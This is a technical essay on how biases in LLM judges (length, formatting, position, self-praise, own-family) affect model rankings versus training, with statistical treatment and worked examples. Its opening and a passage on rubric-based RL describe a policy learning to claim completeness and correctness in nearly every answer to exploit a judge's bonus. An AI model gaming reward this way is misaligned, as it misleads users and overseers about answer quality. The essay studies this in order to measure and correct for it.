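# Judge biases that leave model rankings intact but steer training

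## How judges are used to rank models and to train them

People who build language models often use another language model, called a judge, to grade the output. In evaluation, the judge scores answers from several finished models so that developers or the public can rank the models. In training, it scores answers from one unfinished model, and an algorithm adjusts that model so that its later answers score higher.

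A judge can rank models correctly but still give scores that are bad for training. Suppose a judge adds an undeserved point whenever an answer contains a claim to be complete and correct. If ten models include such claims about equally often, they all gain about the same amount, and their order still comes out right. But if an eleventh model is trained on the same judge's scores, its answers that contain the claim earn an extra point, so training makes them more common. After enough rounds, the model may include the claim in nearly every answer, good or bad.

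### What a judge is

Judges come in two forms, which *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls generative and discriminative. A generative judge is an ordinary chat model that receives the user's request, one or more answers and grading instructions. It writes a verdict, usually with a few lines of reasoning. A discriminative judge is a language model fine-tuned to output a single number. The common example is the reward model. Its makers collect pairs of answers in which a person picked the better one, then adjust the model until the picked answers tend to get the higher numbers.

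Here, "judge" means either a reward model or a prompted chat model, whether it is used to rank models or to train them. Reward models are named for their role in training, but people also use them for ranking, and they also train models on the verdicts of prompted chat models. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), for instance, tested eight reward models and ten chat models on the same ranking task.

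Developers use judges to rank and train models because human graders are slow and expensive. In mathematics or programming, a short program can sometimes do the grading instead, by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests, but essays and medical advice can't be checked this way.

### Scoring one answer, comparing two

A judge can score answers one at a time. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning first and the number last. Gera and colleagues got scores from chat models in three other ways. The first was to ask for a score between 0 and 100. The second was to ask for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good" and convert it to a number from 1 to 5. The third was to ask whether the answer was good and use the probabilities the model assigned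 to "yes" and "no" as its first word. The score is then the "yes" probability divided by the sum of the two, so 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" gives 0.75.

The alternative is to show the judge two answers to the same request and ask which is better. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a typical recent protocol. The judge sees the request and both answers without the models' names, writes at most three sentences of justification, and ends with A, B or a tie. The judge does every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, because their order can sway the verdict. A model wins only if the judge picks it both times, and any other result counts as a tie.

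Comparing models in pairs takes more judge calls than scoring their answers one at a time. With *m* prompts and *n* models, single scores take *mn* calls, while comparing all pairs in both orders takes *mn*(*n* − 1) (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*). For ten models and 500 prompts, that is 5,000 calls against 45,000. A common shortcut is to compare every model with one fixed reference model, which reduces the number of calls to roughly that of single scoring.

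Anyone who has single scores can also turn them into comparisons by letting the higher score win. If the judge gives one of the two answers an undeserved point, that point counts toward which answer wins.

### From verdicts to a leaderboard

A leaderboard ranks finished models by an overall score. Researchers call each of these models a system, to distinguish it from the model that does the judging. Three widely used methods turn thousands of verdicts into one score per system.

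The simplest way to rank systems is to give them all the same prompts, have the judge score each answer, and compare the systems' mean scores. A few evaluators use the median instead, but this tends to fail when the scale is coarse because, as Gera and colleagues point out, many systems get exactly the same median.

The simplest score computed from comparisons is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a system wins. Some evaluators count a tie as half a win, and others leave ties out. The win rate works well if all systems have met the same opponents. On a public leaderboard they usually haven't, so a system that won 60% of its comparisons against weak opponents would rank above one that won 50% against the best.

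Bradley–Terry strength deals with this. The method is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each system a positive number, its strength, and assumes that system *i* beats system *j* with probability

*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

A system of strength 3 should thus beat a system of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the set of strengths that would make the recorded wins and losses most probable. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) explains that, unlike counting wins, this method estimates all the strengths jointly from all the comparisons. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two systems that were never compared can still be placed on the same scale if they share opponents.

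*RankJudge* (2026), which uses the Bradley–Terry model to rate judges against test items, notes that ranking by strength gives the same order as ranking by raw wins when every judge has faced every item. Leaderboards mostly show strengths on the Elo scale used in chess, which is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. A strength ratio of 3 is about 191 points on this scale. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the ratios between strengths, so doubling every strength does not change the predicted win rates.

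The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed systems and vote for the better one. Arena's leaderboard software fits Bradley–Terry models to those votes. Since July 2026 Arena has also published provisional scores, labelled AutoEval, for newly launched systems while human votes accumulate. To produce them, Arena takes real requests that another system has already answered and has the new system answer them too. A reward model then acts as the judge in place of visitors, scoring each answer separately. Arena converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the new answer is better. These machine votes go into the same ranking calculation as the human votes on the other systems.

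### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Researchers check how well a judge ranks models by comparing its ranking with one they trust more, usually one made from human votes. They usually measure agreement with a rank correlation, most often Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. Tau is easier to calculate by hand because it depends only on whether the two rankings put each pair of models in the same order.

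Say that human voters rank three systems A, B, C, from best to worst, and a judge ranks them A, C, B. There are three pairs. Both rankings put A above B, and both put A above C. They disagree about B and C. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total number of pairs:

τ = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. With only three systems and no ties, the two values in between are 0.33 and −0.33, so a single swap of neighbours looks like a disaster. The same swap among ten systems touches one pair out of 45 and leaves tau at about 0.96. A value of tau means little until one knows how many systems went into it, and how far apart they were. (A variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties.)

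Tau measures only how closely a judge's ordering of systems matches a particular reference ordering. A judge that scores every system three points too high, or doubles every gap between systems, still gets a perfect 1 if the order is right. Tau also doesn't show which individual answers the judge got wrong, because it uses only the order of the systems' average scores. Han and Kim caution that Arena votes, when used as the reference, reflect what voters prefer, which may not be what is correct. If voters favor confident prose, a judge with the same bias will agree with them more.

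### Training on a judge's scores

In training, the judge evaluates only one model, called the policy. For each prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every answer it might give. It picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question in many ways, and training shifts probability among those answers.

The training program takes a prompt and draws several answers from the policy. The judge gives each answer a score, called the reward. The program then adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scored answers more likely and lower-scored ones less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes, "higher" means above the group's average. If four answers to a prompt score 5, 6, 6 and 7, the average is 6. The answer with 7 becomes more likely, the answer with 5 becomes less likely, and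 the two with 6 get no push from their scores. If all four get the same score, the group contributes nothing to training, however good or bad the answers were. The program repeats this with new prompts and answers, often for hundreds of steps or more.

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the judge grades answers against a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, instruction following and healthcare among the method's uses. In other methods, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the policy trains on a collection of these choices rather than directly on scores. These methods also depend on the judge's verdicts about individual answers.

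A program that only maximises the judge's score might move the policy far from the starting model. Many training set-ups therefore include a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With the penalty, training favours an answer that the starting model would almost never have written only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

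The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, not on whether its answers have become better or merely get higher scores from the judge, so it can hold back both kinds of change. The judge's score is the only part of the procedure that carries any information about which answers are good.

### The biases that researchers commonly report

All judges make mistakes, many of them from lack of knowledge, and Zhou and colleagues distinguish these from biases. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because the explanation sounded reasonable has made a mistake. A judge is biased if its verdict changes systematically with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of the answers stays the same. What counts as irrelevant depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. For example, neat formatting is irrelevant to factual accuracy but partly relevant to how much readers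 like an answer.

Five biases come up again and again:

- Length bias: a longer answer gets the better verdict although it is no better, or is worse.
- Formatting bias: headings, bold type and tidy lists raise the score whatever the content. Zhou and colleagues call this "beauty bias".
- Position bias: in a comparison, the answer in a particular slot has an advantage over the other, whatever the two contain.
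- Self-praise bias: an answer scores higher for commending itself, for example by stating that it meets every requirement. Wang and colleagues include this among the biases they study.
- Own-family preference: the judge favours its own answers, or those of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) distinguishes the two as self-bias and family-bias.

Some judge biases have been documented since language models were first used as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) discussed position bias, a bias towards longer answers (which it called verbosity bias), and the possibility that judges favour their own answers.

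The five biases differ in how much a policy can exploit them. The layout of the comparison determines position, so a model cannot get the favoured position by changing its writing, and swapping the order removes much of the bias. Length, formatting and self-praise are part of the answer, so a model can vary them from one attempt to the next. Own-family preference is harder to classify. A model cannot change who built it, but if the judge is reacting to wording habits the family shares, those habits may well be stronger in some of the model's answers than in others.

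## Three parts of a judge's error

A bias disturbs a ranking only if the undeserved points fall unevenly across the systems. To see how they fall, write the judge's score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as a sum:

*S* = *q*(*x*, *y*) + *a*(*x*) + *b* · *f*(*x*, *y*) + noise

The first term, *q*, is target quality, which is what the judge is supposed to measure, in points on the judge's scale. The offset, *a*, is an error the judge makes equally on every answer to the same prompt. For example, a judge might mark all answers to legal questions a point too low. The variable *f* is 1 if the answer shows the biased feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the bonus, *b*, is the number of points the judge adds when the feature is there. Noise is random error that averages to zero, as when the same judge gives the same answer a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow.

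Wang and colleagues use nearly the same formula, without the offset, and build judges to fit it. An ordinary judge scores the answer, a second model checks for one chosen feature and returns 1 or 0, and the program adds 0.5 to the score if the result is 1.

Real biases are more complicated than this. For a length bias, *f* might be the word count in hundreds and *b* the points per hundred words. With several biases, each gets its own term. But an on/off feature with a fixed bonus is enough to show how a bias affects a ranking.

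### Averaging over a leaderboard

Suppose that several systems answer the same prompts, that one judge scores them all, and that there are enough prompts for the noise to average out. The mean score of system *i* is then its mean quality *Q*ᵢ, plus the mean offset, plus *b* times *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the prevalence of the feature: the share of the system's answers that show it. Let *p̄* be the mean prevalence over all the systems. The bias in system *i*'s average splits into two pieces:

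*b* · *p*ᵢ = *b* · *p̄* + *b* · (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)

The piece *b* · *p̄* is the common-mode part, which is the same for every system. The piece *b* · (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) is the differential part, which depends on how far the system departs from the mean. With the offset, that makes three parts of error in each average. Subtract one system's average from another's, and both the offset and the common-mode part drop out:

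*S̄*ᵢ − *S̄*ⱼ = (*Q*ᵢ − *Q*ⱼ) + *b* · (*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ)

The judge from the opening example now scores three systems. It adds 1 point when a response includes a claim to be complete and correct, and its offset is zero.

| System | Quality | Prevalence | Common-mode part | Differential part | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 30% | +0.30 | 0.00 | 6.30 |
| B | 6.5 | 32% | +0.30 | +0.02 | 6.82 |
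| C | 7.0 | 28% | +0.30 | −0.02 | 7.28 |

Every score is too high by about 0.3, but the order is still right. The measured gap between A and B is 0.52 instead of 0.50, and the gap between B and C is 0.46. Two systems would swap places only if the differential parts favoured the worse one by more than the quality gap. If the judge also took a point off every score, the averages would be 5.30, 5.82 and 6.28, with the same gaps.

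In this example, the differential parts are smaller than the noise. If the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 1 point, an average over 500 prompts is typically off by 1/√500, or about 0.045 points. That is more than twice the 0.02-point advantage the bias gives B.

The split depends on which systems are in the comparison. Adding a system D that makes the claim in 90% of its answers raises the mean prevalence from 30% to 45%. The common-mode part is now 0.45, D has a differential part of +0.45, and A's differential part falls from zero to −0.15, even though neither the judge nor A has changed. So describing a judge's length bias as "common-mode" only makes sense if the systems are named.

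### Harshness, position, length and family

A harsh judge is the clearest example of an offset. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on the same essays. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to all scores does not change a correlation.

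Harshness does matter when a score has to clear a fixed line. When Sunkavalli calibrated the judges on essays that people had marked, the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10% in the worst case. Harshness also matters when different judges score different systems. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that a system with a lenient judge can then outrank a better one with a strict judge. Even using one judge may not prevent this, since Sunkavalli found that a change of model version moved scores by up to 133 points. On a ten-point scale that would be 1.33, more than the distance between A and C. If a leaderboard scored some systems before such a change and others after it, the offset would become a differential bias.

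Position bias depends on where an answer appears, not on the answer itself, so the formula above has no term for it. The judge in effect adds a constant, positive or negative, to the first answer's score. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated this constant for fifteen judges. Some favored the first answer and others the second, and for some the bias was very large. By their estimate, DeepSeek-chat would pick the second of two equally good answers about 92% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the bias, because each answer then gets the advantage once.

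Position bias cancels out only if each system appears about equally often in each slot. Katoch and colleagues reanalysed comparisons from MT-Bench, an older test of chat models, in which claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and llama-13b appeared first far more often than second. A judge that favours the second slot would therefore favour claude-v1, making the position bias differential. How much this mattered in MT-Bench is unclear, because the confidence interval for the overall position preference included zero. Judging each pair in both orders also doesn't remove other biases. Xu and colleagues tested how well judges could find the five best answers in a pool. A majority vote over both orders found 61% of them, the same share as simply counting wins, because it did not correct the judges' bias towards elaborate answers.

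Length is a property of the answer, so a judge's length bias can be either common-mode or differential. It is mostly common-mode among systems that write at similar length, but becomes differential when one system writes twice as much as the others. Choosing what *f* should stand for also takes some care. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content, but marked down answers padded with obvious filler. That judge rewards the appearance of substance, so a word count would measure the prevalence of the wrong feature.

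Own-family preference is differential almost by definition, because the feature's prevalence is 100% in answers from the judge's family and 0% in all others. If A alone came from the judge's maker and the bonus were 1 point, A would gain 0.67 relative to the mean and B and C would each lose 0.33. The preference is not differential when all the answers being compared come from the judge's family. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged different set-ups of a document-search pipeline. It had also written all the answers, so its preference for its own writing did not favor any set-up.

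This preference would be a differential bias, but its strength is much less certain, and it may not exist. Katoch and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4 judge's family preference on MT-Bench would make a model from its own family win about 60% of comparisons with an equally good model from another family. They give no confidence interval, and their combined correction for position, length and family moved the favoured provider's models up, whereas removing favouritism alone should have moved them down. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) made 14 comparisons of judges with agents from their own family. Two showed the judge favouring its own family, one showed a Llama judge being harsher on Llama, and the rest were inconclusive. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), an apparent family preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for which kinds of fault each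 judge had been shown.

### The same distinction in electronics, epidemiology and psychometrics

The term "common-mode" comes from electronics. A differential amplifier amplifies the difference between its two input voltages. The average of the two voltages is the common-mode signal, and interference that both wires of a cable pick up mostly ends up there. Ideally the common-mode signal has no effect on the output. Analog Devices' *Op Amp Common-Mode Rejection Ratio (CMRR)* explains that some of it gets through in practice, and uses a ratio to measure how well the amplifier rejects it. If changing the output by 1 volt takes either a difference of *Y* volts between the inputs or *X* volts on both, the ratio is *X*/*Y*.

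Subtracting two systems' averages removes the common-mode part completely only if the bonus is a fixed number of points. In practice, the bonus shrinks near the top of the scale. If the judge can't score above 10, an answer that deserves 9.5 gains only half a point from a 1-point bonus. A very good system then gains less than a mediocre one from the same prevalence, and some of the common-mode bias affects the ranking.

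Epidemiology is the closer parallel for judges that only pass or fail an answer, because epidemiologists deal with errors in yes/no classifications, such as sick or healthy. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* sets out the standard terms. Misclassification is non-differential if its probability is the same in the groups being compared, and differential otherwise. Non-differential error can still bias the comparison. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that if patients in both arms of a clinical trial are misclassified as improved or not improved at the same rates, the treatment usually looks less effective than it is.

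The same thing happens with a pass/fail judge. Suppose two systems are right 50% and 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the rates that *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses as its running example. The judged success rates are 47.5% and 56.0%, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The shrinking factor, 0.85, is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, known as Youden's *J*. As long as *J* is positive and both acceptance rates are the same for the two systems, the judge ranks them in the right order.

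The judge's error was −2.5 points for the weaker system and −4.0 for the stronger, because the stronger system has more right answers for the judge to reject. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives the general rule that the error in a comparison is the difference between the two sides' net errors, which can differ even when the error rates are equal. So error that is "non-differential" in the epidemiologist's sense still has a differential part in the sense used here, though that part only narrows the gap between the systems.

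If the error rates differ, the gap can grow or shrink. Crayton compared how often models made false claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer had a good overall F1 score (a summary of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Those rates are rough because each prompt had 48 answers. On 300 matched cases, one prompt raised false claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference rater, which is itself a language model.

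Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and ratings, has worked on harsh raters for longest. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied a British clinical exam for physicians in which two examiners watch the same encounter and mark it independently. Everything except the examiner is identical, so if one of them keeps giving lower marks, the cause is the examiner. Their statistical model, of a type named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, expresses the chance of a higher mark on a log-odds scale:

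log-odds = candidate's ability − difficulty of the test − difficulty of the mark − examiner's stringency

Stringency is an offset here because it lowers every candidate's chances by the same amount on that scale. It cancels out when comparing candidates who had the same examiners, but these candidates had different ones. Across 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners, stringency accounted for about 12% of the variance that the model assigned to candidates, tests and examiners. Adjusting for it would have changed the result for 4.1% of candidates.

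Severity that changes with some feature of the item being rated, such as which group a comment attacks, is called differential rater functioning. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested for both this and overall severity by fitting Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of how hateful social media comments were. They found that the language models differed from human raters in both respects.

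### Three meanings of "shared"

People often reassure themselves that a bias is "shared" and therefore harmless. That can mean at least three things, and they don't go together.

A bias shared by all systems is called common-mode. It cancels when the systems' averages are compared, even if it varies from answer to answer. In the running example, the bias raises each system's average by about 0.30. For A, it does this by adding a full point to three in ten answers and nothing to the rest. That difference between answers would affect training on A's answers.

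An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt is an offset. It changes no comparison between those answers, whether they come from one system or several. Being the same for every answer is a much stronger condition than leaving model rankings intact, and a bonus for length or self-praise doesn't meet it when the answers differ in that feature.

Biases shared by all judges do not cancel at all. Li reanalysed the verdicts of 15 automatic evaluators, all but one of them language models, on four agents that carried out tasks on websites. All 15 accepted the failures of the weakest agent, Llama 3.3, less often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 6.7 percentage points on average. All 15 accepted the failures of the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often, by 5.0 points. The error therefore differed between agents even though the judges agreed on its direction. It happened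 to run in the same direction as the true differences between the agents, so it mostly exaggerated real gaps.

Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence about whether a bias cancels. It does affect whether a panel of judges would help, because averaging can dilute one judge's bias but not a bias they all share. Some biases do differ between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias towards long answers varied by model family, and among the fifteen judges of Xu and colleagues the estimated preference for elaboration ranged from strongly positive to clearly negative. For other errors, a panel helps little. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the best single judge scored 0.81 at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, and six judges together scored about 0.85. Shared errors would explain the small gain, but so would adding five weaker judges to a strong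 one.

### Bias relative to a target

One objection is that many readers like long, tidy answers, and some like to be told that an answer is complete, so a judge that rewards these things may be measuring what people want.

Whether a claim to be correct adds quality depends on the target, so *q* has to be quality relative to a stated target. If the target is factual accuracy, the claim adds nothing and the full 1-point bonus is bias. If the target is reader satisfaction, and readers value the claim at 0.4 points, then 0.4 of the bonus counts toward *q* and the other 0.6 is bias. System A's quality becomes 6.12, bias adds 0.18, and the judge's average is still 6.30.

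Since the average is the same either way, the judge's scores can't show which description is right. Xu and colleagues prove the equivalent result for comparisons. If each answer has its own unknown quality, shifting any amount from the bonus into quality leaves the probability of every verdict unchanged. They checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split. That information has to come from outside the judge's verdicts, usually from people who judged the answers with the target in mind.

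Xu and colleagues also show how much the choice matters. LLMBar is a collection of answer pairs in which people have labelled the better one, and some pairs are built so that the worse answer looks more attractive. In one group of these, the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini chose it in 40%. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer was better in 56% and GPT-4o-mini chose it in 55%, so there was no excess to remove. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, people tended to rate longer summaries higher. Correcting for length there reduced the share of the best summaries recovered from 52% to 43%.

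In other cases the official target is open to dispute. Li had four judges assess two customer-service agents on τ-bench, a test whose reward depends on whether the agent leaves the company's database in the right state. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the reward ignores. If the database is all that counts, this is a large differential bias. A company that also cares how its agents handle customers might think the judge's scores captured something the reward leaves out.

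## When a ranking survives a biased judge

Once the target is settled, whether a biased judge ranks two systems correctly depends on how far apart they are in quality and how unevenly the bias affects them. How to compare these factors depends on whether the judge gives scores, pass/fail verdicts or pairwise choices.

### Average scores

For scores, the condition follows from the formula for the difference between two averages. If system *i* is better than system *j*, the judge reverses them only when

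*b* · (*p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ) > *Q*ᵢ − *Q*ⱼ

A biased judge reverses the ranking of two systems only if the worse one shows the feature the judge favors so much more often that the bonus times the prevalence gap exceeds the quality gap. With a bonus of 1 point and a quality gap of 0.5, the prevalence gap must exceed 50 percentage points. In the running example, system B (quality 6.5) claims to be complete and correct in 32% of its answers, so system A (quality 6.0) would have to make the claim in more than 82% to overtake it. If a new version of A were no better but made the claim in 90% of its answers, its average score would rise from 6.30 to 6.90, above B's 6.82 but still below C's 7.28.

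A bonus for an on/off feature can't make a system outrank one that is better by more than the bonus, because the rates at which two systems use the feature differ by at most 100 percentage points. A length bias has no such limit. If a judge adds 0.1 points per hundred words, a system that averages 700 words gains half a point on one that averages 200. When a judge has several biases, their effects add up and may partly cancel. A system with long but plainly formatted answers might gain on length and lose on formatting.

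*CyclicJudge* (2026) notes that competing models are routinely less than 0.5 points apart. If two models are 0.1 points apart, a 1-point bonus for some feature reverses their ranking when the weaker model shows that feature just over 10 percentage points more often.

### Pass/fail verdicts

A pass/fail judge can go wrong on right answers and on wrong ones, so the condition has more terms. Let *θ* be the share of a system's answers that are right, *r* the judge's rate of accepting right answers, and *w* its rate of accepting wrong ones. Then

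pass rate = *r* · *θ* + *w* · (1 − *θ*) = *J* · *θ* + *w*

where *J* = *r* − *w* is Youden's *J*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply this classical formula to win rates as well, with *θ* as the share of comparisons in which people prefer a given system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does so for comparisons between an older model, Alpaca-13B, and its opponents on Chatbot Arena. There, *r* is how often the judge picks Alpaca when people did, and *w* is how often it picks Alpaca when people preferred the opponent.

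If *r* and *w* are the same for two systems, *w* cancels out of the difference between their pass rates, leaving *J* times the true gap, as in the earlier example. The smaller gap is harder to tell from noise. With a *J* of 0.3, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 3, and detecting it takes roughly eleven times as many prompts as with a perfect judge. A judge with a *J* of zero gives every system the same pass rate, and one with a negative *J* reverses the ranking.

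A judge whose error rates differ between two systems can reverse their order, even if the judge is quite good. In the earlier example, the two systems are right 50% and 60% of the time. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers from both, but 5% of the stronger system's wrong answers and 25% of the weaker system's, perhaps because the weaker system explains its mistakes more convincingly. The stronger system then passes 56.0% of the time and the weaker one 57.5%. The order flips once the judge accepts more than 22% of the weaker system's wrong answers. It would also flip if the judge accepted 5% of wrong answers from both systems but fewer than about 76% of the stronger system's right answers.

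Equal *J* is not enough to prevent this. A judge with *r* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.3 for one system, and *r* = 0.7 and *w* = 0.1 for another, has a *J* of 0.6 for both, yet it gives the first system 20 extra points. Rearranging the formula shows what matters. The difference between the pass rates of systems *i* and *j* is

*J*ⱼ · (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) + *θ*ᵢ · (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) + (1 − *θ*ᵢ) · (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)

The first term is the real difference, scaled down by *J*. The second part comes from the judge treating the two systems differently. If it is negative and larger in magnitude than the first term, the better system *i* scores lower than the other. When a system gets most of its answers right, this second part depends mostly on how the judge treats right answers.

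The false-alarm rates that Crayton measured under different prompts differ enough that they would reverse the result in the example above. However, none of the three differences that Crayton checked on matched cases changed direction.

Rates are unequal partly because judges share some mistakes with the systems they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to grade other models on questions with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from its own provider, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. If one model is weaker than the judge and another is stronger, this mostly narrows the gap between their scores. Their ranking is more likely to reverse if two models are close in accuracy and one shares more of the judge's mistakes.

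A judge's error can also differ for a system that behaves unusually. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrated a judge on one system's answers to Chatbot Arena prompts and checked whether the calibration held for four others. It held for a near-copy, a premium model and a system with a different prompt, but failed for one designed to be unhelpful. The reference grades came from GPT-5, a stronger model than the judge, rather than from people. Still, the result suggests that assuming equal error is more reasonable for systems that behave alike.

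### Gemma against Qwen on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied how a judge's *J* affects a comparison when it is low or differs between models, first in simulations and then on real answers. The study compares raw pass rates with corrected ones. The main correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, solves the pass-rate formula for *θ* by subtracting *w* from the pass rate and dividing by *J*. Estimating *w* and *J* requires a calibration set of answers whose correctness is already known. To save on labelling, an evaluator might use one model's calibration set for both models. Then *w* cancels, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by *J*.

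In the simulations, model B was truly 5 points better than model A. One series held *J* at 0.3 for A and raised it for B. With both at 0.3, the expected raw gap was 1.5 points, so raw scores already understated the difference. The shared correction got steadily worse as the two values of *J* moved apart. By the time B's *J* reached 0.6, the correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap less often.

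The other series kept the difference in *J* at 0.05 and varied A's *J*. Raw scores were nearly right only when A's *J* was highest. The shared correction's intervals missed the true value too often even at moderate values of *J*, because dividing by *J* magnifies any mismatch between the models. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, performed much better in both series. It starts from each model's accuracy on its own labelled answers, then adjusts for how the judge's pass rate differs between those answers and the unlabelled ones.

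For the real test, Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, so the true accuracies were known. Fiedler compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, chosen because they perform similarly. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and the model's reasoning without the final answer letter, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration, and based the shared correction only on Qwen's labels. The gaps below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

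| Subject | Judge | *J* for Gemma 3 | *J* for Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw gap | Gap after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
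| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

Gemma 3 was the better model in all four subjects, though only barely in math. Before any correction, the raw verdicts favoured Qwen in five of the eight comparisons, and in four of those (both in math and both in biology) the 95% interval excluded zero. In biology, the shared correction only made an existing reversal two or three times larger, although Fiedler's abstract presents the sign reversal as a failure of shared calibration. Dividing by a positive *J* never changes a sign, so the shared correction can neither cause a reversal nor repair one.

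The biology result came mostly from how Mistral Large treated right answers. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It also accepted 60.5% of Qwen's wrong answers and 65.2% of Gemma 3's. In the rearranged formula, the real difference between the models contributes +1.8 points, the treatment of right answers −18.5, and the treatment of wrong answers +1.1. Together these predict a gap of −15.6, reasonably close to the −12.7 on the test questions. Fiedler stresses how often the judges accepted Gemma 3's wrong answers, but Mistral Large accepted Qwen's nearly as often.

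Fiedler doesn't explain why the judges rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's right answers in biology. Own-family preference would push Gemma 4 31B to favor its predecessor, but it accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's right answers and 97.5% of Qwen's. The other judge also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's, which hints that the cause lies in the answers themselves. Perhaps some of them contained too little reasoning to assess once the final letter was removed. If that guess is right, the judges were partly measuring something other than agreement with the answer key.

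The law questions show the opposite case. Mistral Large put Gemma 3's accuracy at 72.3% when it was 33.4%, and Qwen's at 69.8% when it was 30.8%. Both estimates were about 39 points too high, so the gap between them was almost exactly right. In engineering, Gemma 4 31B underestimated both models by about 15 points and also got the gap right. Fiedler attributes this to luck. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone when such errors will cancel, and on the same law questions the other judge, which had a much higher *J*, ranked the two models in the wrong order.

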